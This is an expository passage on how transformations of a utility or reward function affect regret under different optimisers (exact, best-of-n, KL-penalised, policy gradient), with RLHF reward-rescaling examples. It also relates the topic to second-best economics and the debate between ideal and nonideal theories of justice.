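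The way people answer can also indicate how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to choose, and recovers differences in utility better than a model fitted to the choices alone. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded answers, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and learns from the data how large a difference in reward each grade represents. Both methods still need an assumption about how response times or grades relate to utility, and comparisons between people also require assuming that these signals mean the same for everyone.

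Another response is to stop looking for a single policy that is best for everybody. Suppose half of all users assign 1 to one response and 0 to another, and the other half do the reverse. Any fixed policy has an average utility of 1/2, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can achieve 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop a method that, as the data grow, meets Gölz and colleagues' bound within every group at once, even when the groups overlap.

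Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They also prove that if almost all members of a group share a favourite that the model is free to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1. Comparisons are then enough to find the group's best response, even though they do not show how much anyone likes it.

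## When the best state is missed or out of reach

A max-preserving transformation is safe for someone who always picks a best feasible state. People and machines often don't, because they stop searching early, choose partly at random, or find that they cannot bring about the best state.

### Just below the optimum

Let three states have true utilities u = (10, 9, 0), and let v = (10, 0, 9.9). Both functions are highest at the first state, so v is a max-preserving transformation of u. But someone who uses v and accepts a shortfall of up to 0.1 may choose the third state. Their regret in true utility is then 10, the largest possible here. If they used u instead, their regret would be at most 0.1.

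Demanding more precision does not help if v can be any max-preserving transformation. For any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, let v be 1 at the maximisers of u, 1 − ε at one worst state of u, and 0 everywhere else. Then v has the same maximisers as u, but the only other state within ε of its maximum is that worst state. This construction requires that a worst feasible state exists and that at least one other state is below the best. We measure the tolerance as a share of v's range because otherwise dividing v by a large number could make any shortfall look small.

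Neth requires utility to be continuous and to increase in every feature. This rules out such a list of numbers, but the problem remains. In the happiness and beauty example, adding the cost function c to u left the maximisers unchanged, and so does adding 20c. The new function ranges from −360 at (0, 0) to 6.64 at the best state. Maximising happiness leads to (4.25, 0), which spends the whole budget, so the function's value there is still 4.25. That is less than 1% of the range below the maximum, although this state and the opposite corner have the greatest regret of all the ways to spend the whole budget. The state (3, 3) has a higher true utility of 6 but is 22% of the range below the maximum, because the new function penalises unspent budget so heavily.

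An order-preserving v gives more protection, since the second-best state under v is also second-best under u, but it does not limit the regret. If u is (10, 0.1, 0) and v is (10, 9.9, 0), choosing the second state loses 1% of v's range but 99% of u's. Only a positive affine v keeps the two percentages equal in general. Regret is also bounded if v is always within δ of u. A state whose value under v is within ε of the maximum then has a regret of at most ε + 2δ, because v can be δ too high at the chosen state and δ too low at the best one.

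For sequential decisions, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove a guarantee of this kind that allows for harmless changes to the rewards. They replace each reward function with a standard version shared by all functions that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, then divide it by its size so that doubling the rewards has no effect. They measure the distance between the results. If one reward function ranks a second policy at least as high as a first, then switching to the second loses, under the other reward function, at most a constant times this distance, as a share of that function's range. Some such switch also loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so no measure with the same guarantees can be much tighter.

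The distance is zero only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Two functions that share a best policy can still be far apart. For example, if (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9.9) are the rewards for three actions in a single situation, their distance under one version of the measure is 1.68, on a scale from 0 for the same order to 2 for the opposite order. Uncorrelated functions would be 1.41 apart, so these two are closer to opposite than to equivalent.

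In a test on 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. An older measure, which was invariant to potential shaping but not to redistribution, had a correlation of 0.778. Skalse and colleagues had already suggested in their paper on invariance that the order of all policies should be preserved, not just the set of best ones, because learning algorithms often miss the optimum.

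### What an optimiser depends on

The harm v does also depends on how the optimiser works. Let u be (2, 1, 0) for the states A, B and C, and let v be (2, 0, 1.9), which has the same maximiser. The reference distribution, which applies without any optimisation, gives each state a probability of 1/3, so expected true utility is 1.

An exact maximiser picks A under both functions and gets 2.

Best-of-n sampling draws n states from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest utility. With two draws, the probability that both miss the top state is 4/9, so the top state is kept with probability 5/9. The bottom state is kept only if both draws land on it, which has probability 1/9, and this leaves 3/9 for the middle state. Under u, the middle state is B, and expected true utility is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1)/9, or about 1.44. Under v, the middle state is C and the bottom state is B, so expected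 true utility is (5 × 2 + 1 × 1)/9, or about 1.22.

A penalised maximiser chooses a probability for every state to maximise expected utility minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference distribution. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a state's new probability and its reference probability, weighted by the new probabilities. The solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(u/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers of language models use such a penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour.

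With λ = 1, the factors under u are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an expected true utility of 1.58. Under v, the factors are 7.39, 1 and 6.69, and the probabilities are 0.49, 0.07 and 0.44. Expected true utility falls to 1.05, so almost all the benefit of optimising is lost.

The table compares the three optimisers on several transformations of u. Each entry is the expected true utility.

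| Function maximised | Exact maximiser | Best of two | Penalised maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| u + 5 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| 2u | 2 | 1.44 | 1.85 |
| (2, 1.9, 0), same order | 2 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| v = (2, 0, 1.9), same maximum | 2 | 1.22 | 1.05 |

The exact maximiser depends only on which state has the highest utility, and best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the states. The penalised maximiser depends on the differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility multiplies all its factors by e⁵, which the rescaling removes, but doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the penalty. The penalised maximiser therefore needs a fixed unit of utility, which choices between lotteries do not require.

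The same is true in sequential problems. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy whose action probabilities depend exponentially on the actions' values determines the rewards up to potential shaping and redistribution. Multiplying all the rewards by 2 would therefore change such a policy.

Optimising v can be worse than not optimising at all. Suppose the reference distribution gives A a probability of 0.01, B 0.5 and C 0.49, so expected true utility starts at 0.52. Maximising v with λ = 1 lowers it to 0.17, and taking the best of two lowers it to 0.29. A is so rare that both methods mostly choose between B and C, which v ranks in the wrong order.

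*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the exact loss from maximising a proxy under this kind of penalty. The formula compares the ideal distribution, which maximises true utility under the penalty, with the one the proxy produces. Multiplying each ideal probability by e^((v − u)/λ) and rescaling gives the proxy's distribution. In the example with equal reference probabilities, the errors v − u are 0, −1 and 1.9, so with λ = 1 they multiply B's probability by 0.37 and C's by 6.69 before rescaling. An error that is the same for every state does no harm, because rescaling cancels it.

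Since λ divides the error in the exponent, Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that a weaker penalty makes a faulty proxy more harmful. If the proxy has the right maximum, weakening the penalty increases the harm only up to a point, as the following calculation for the same example shows.

| Penalty λ | True utility from maximising u | True utility from maximising v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
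| 1 | 1.58 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 1.96 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Neither function has much influence when the penalty is strong, and the optimiser finds A under both when the penalty is very weak. The loss is greatest in between, where the optimiser is strong enough to prefer C to B but too weak to clearly favour A over C. How weak the penalty must be for the optimiser to find A under v depends on the gap between the two highest values of v, which is 0.1 here. If the gap were 0.001, the penalty would have to be a hundred times weaker for the optimiser to favour A over C as strongly. Knowing that v has the right maximum is therefore of little practical use without some idea of that gap.

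### Rescaling the rewards of language models

Developers face this choice of scale in RLHF. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that reward functions that rank responses the same way can still produce very different models.

Wang and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. The usual fitted reward is the logarithm of the odds of beating the reference. With λ = 1, training on it multiplies the slightly better response's probability relative to the other by about 10. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which multiplies the relative probability by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Both rewards rank the two responses the same way, but the transformed reward puts little weight on differences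 between responses that are already good, where a fitted reward function is unlikely to be reliable.

The transformation also affects how developers can combine two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each goal, while another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The original rewards are log odds, and they have the same sum for both responses because the odds multiply to 81 in each case. Adding the transformed rewards in effect multiplies the probabilities, much as Nash's bargaining rule multiplies gains. This favours the balanced response, which gets 0.81 against about 0.45 for the other. In experiments that pursued both goals, the transformed rewards led to better models at every distance from the original model. With the untransformed rewards, performance eventually fell as the model moved further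 away.

Another option is to discard the differences and keep only the order. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward for a response with the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. A strictly increasing transformation of the reward does not change this share. In the example with three states, the shares are 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17 for both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0), so a penalised maximiser would now behave the same way with either function.

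The developer can then put the shares on a scale that suits how people will use the model. Balashankar and colleagues recommend a steep exponential scale that emphasises the top of the ranking when a user will generate four responses and keep the best, and one that emphasises the bottom when an attacker will generate four and keep the most harmful. Compared with the best earlier methods, win rates against the original model rose by up to 8% for summaries in the best-of-four setting and up to 5% in the worst-of-four setting.

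These shares also connect best-of-n sampling with the penalised maximiser. If ties are impossible, best-of-n sampling multiplies a response's original probability by nCⁿ⁻¹, where C is the share of responses that the response beats. A penalised maximiser produces the same distribution if the reward is log C and λ is 1/(n − 1).

Using only the order of the utilities can lose surprisingly little expected utility. In the example with three equally likely states, taking the best of two under u gives an expected utility of 1.444 at a KL divergence of 0.162. No distribution that close to the reference can do better than 1.455. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained for summarising and for safety. Best-of-n sampling stayed near the theoretical limit for n up to 10,000, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short. This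 cannot hold for every reward function, because an order-preserving change to the rewards moves the limit but leaves the output of best-of-n sampling the same.

Under GRPO, a positive affine transformation of the rewards hardly changes the signal from which the model learns. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation plus a small constant. Other order-preserving transformations do change the signal. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become signals of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, while rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 become about 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41.

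For tasks with a right answer, the reward is often 1 or 0. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, with this reward, several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, the function is log p. For GRPO, it is the arcsine of √p.

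All these functions are highest when the model is always right, but if it cannot be, they can rank the remaining options differently, and the algorithms would then lead to different compromises. Suppose a model can be right either half the time on each of two prompts, or 95% of the time on one and 10% on the other. The average of p is higher for the second option (0.525 against 0.5), as is the sum of the arcsines (1.67 against 1.57). The sum of the logarithms is higher for the first (−1.39 against −2.35).

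### Learners that get stuck on the way

The utilities of mediocre states also affect how fast a learner finds the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, which changes a model in small steps that raise its expected reward. In the simplest case it studies, each response has a score that determines its probability. The score changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

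In the earlier rare-optimum case, the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 and the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49, so the average reward is 0.52. A's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.48, or about 0.015, while B's rises at 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. A therefore becomes less likely relative to B at first, even though A is better. Shang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time.

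Changing the utilities to (2, 0, 0) is a max-preserving transformation. The average falls to 0.02, the score of A rises at about 0.020, and that of B falls at 0.010, so A gains on B from the start. Getting the utility of a mediocre state wrong has helped the learner, whereas raising the utility of C to 1.9 harmed the penalised maximiser. We can't predict which of these effects will occur just from knowing that two functions share a maximum.

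The proofs concern a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on full language models. They scored reward functions by ranking accuracy, adjusted for how much each mistake would harm training. The adjusted scores usually predicted a model's performance after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

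### The theory of second best

In all these cases the best state was feasible, even if the optimiser missed it. When it is not feasible, two functions with the same optimum may rank different feasible states highest, as they did when a menu lost its best option. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) why the natural plan of keeping as many features of the ideal as possible can fail.

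Suppose the qth unit of a product is worth 10 − q to its buyer. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes pollution that costs other people 3. The net benefit of q units is 5q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 5. A competitive market with a pollution tax of 3 per unit achieves this, because the price is then 5 and people buy 5 units. Without the tax, the price is 2 and people buy 8. A monopolist charges more and sells 4 units without the tax or 2.5 with it.

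| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| competition with the tax | 5 | 12.5 |
| monopoly without the tax | 4 | 12 |
| monopoly with the tax | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| competition without the tax | 8 | 8 |

If the government cannot tax pollution, it should leave the monopoly alone. Without the tax, monopoly is better than competition by 4, even though competition has one of the ideal's two features and monopoly has neither. The monopoly's high price limits pollution, much as the tax would have.

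Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is more general. Maximising a function under a resource constraint requires meeting a set of conditions, each equating the ratio of two marginal benefits to the ratio of their marginal costs. Lipsey and Lancaster add a constraint that makes one of these conditions impossible to meet. Meeting the others is then generally no longer best, even if it is still possible. The new conditions involve second derivatives, which describe how the features interact, so the location of the original optimum is not enough to determine even the direction in which to depart from the old conditions.

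The theorem includes the words "in general" because it has exceptions. Suppose true utility is x + y + z and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30. In the best state, all three features equal about 3.32. If something holds z at 0, the best response is to raise x and y to about 3.86 each. They should still be equal, because z doesn't affect the tradeoff between them in either the utility or the budget. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston made this point about separable problems in 1965. But the location of the optimum isn't enough to establish that a problem is separable.

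### Whether an ideal helps to compare the alternatives

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls first works out principles for a society whose members comply with them, and leaves the problems of unjust societies to a later part of the theory. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen objects that knowing which society is perfectly just is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing other societies.

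Knowing which option is best is not sufficient to rank the others. Someone who believes that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world could still rank a Picasso above or below a Dalí. Ranking options by their similarity to the best one does not solve the problem. In another of Sen's examples, a person prefers red wine to white but prefers either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. The monopoly example has the same structure.

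We also don't need to know the best option to compare two others. We can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. The claim that u(x) > u(y) involves only x and y, so it can be true even if no best state exists, as when Alice can have any sum below $100. Actual Balance is a comparative condition of this kind, since it compares other states with the present one.

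Both halves of the argument are correct as claims about utility functions. The first is correct because max-preserving transformations need not preserve the ranking of the states below the best one. The dispute is about whether anyone who theorises about an ideal society is trying to learn only which society is best.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus asks when an ideal is useful as a guide to reform. He imagines societies as points on a landscape, where height represents justice and nearby points have similar institutions. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, reformers can reach the top by always going uphill, without knowing where it is. If heights vary at random, a society close to the ideal is no more likely to be just than any other, so moving closer to the ideal doesn't help until reformers reach it. An ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes, where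 the landscape has several peaks but heights still follow some pattern.

In such a landscape, the path to the ideal may pass through societies less just than our own. For example, suppose five societies in a row have justice scores of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 10, and we live in the second. A small reform would move us one step left, to 7, while the ideal is three steps to the right, past 4 and 3. Gaus argues that we know much less about distant societies than about those similar to our own, so pursuing the ideal would mean giving up a fairly certain improvement for a doubtful one, which is the "tyranny" of the title.

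If the ideal scores 10 with probability p and otherwise turns out to score only 3, heading for it has a higher expected score than the local reform when 10p + 3(1 − p) > 7, or p > 4/7. This ignores the time we would spend at 4 and 3 on the way, which makes the journey less attractive. An order-preserving change that raises the local peak from 7 to 9 raises the threshold to 6/7. Gaus's choice is therefore a gamble that neither the location of the ideal nor a complete ranking of societies can settle.

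A. John Simmons defends Rawls's order of work in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). On this view, we use theories for unjust societies to find policies that are permissible, politically possible and likely to bring perfect justice closer. Simmons replies to the mountain example that if we want to reach the highest peak, we should choose between two lower peaks by which is on a good route to it, and it may not matter which of the two is higher. To judge the route, we have to know where the highest peak is.

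Alice's choice between training and working shows what is right about Simmons's reply, since someone who compared only the immediate rewards would tell her to work. But she also needs to know how likely the training is to succeed, because it was not worthwhile when it succeeded only one time in ten. Similarly, comparing two societies as they stand can mislead, but a reformer who accepts Simmons's reply needs to know the goal, the routes to it, and the risks and injustice along the way.

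Pablo Gilabert, in *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory* (2012), doubts that the two approaches are as separate as Sen suggests. The principles that identify a perfectly just society can often also help rank imperfect ones. If justice requires equal basic liberties, for instance, a society that denies them to fewer people is to that extent better. Such a theory supplies at least part of u as well as its maximisers, so Sen's remark about the *Mona Lisa* does not count against it. A theory that located the ideal but supported no such comparisons would still be open to Sen's objection.

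Gilabert also argues for ambitious theories that take political feasibility seriously. Such theories matter because reforms can change what is feasible. In the pollution example, a government that considered only the arrangements open to it would keep the monopoly. One that knew about the ideal could see that making the tax possible would be worth up to 0.5. The government would have to open the market to competition at the same time, because taxing the monopolist alone would lower the net benefit from 12 to 9.4.
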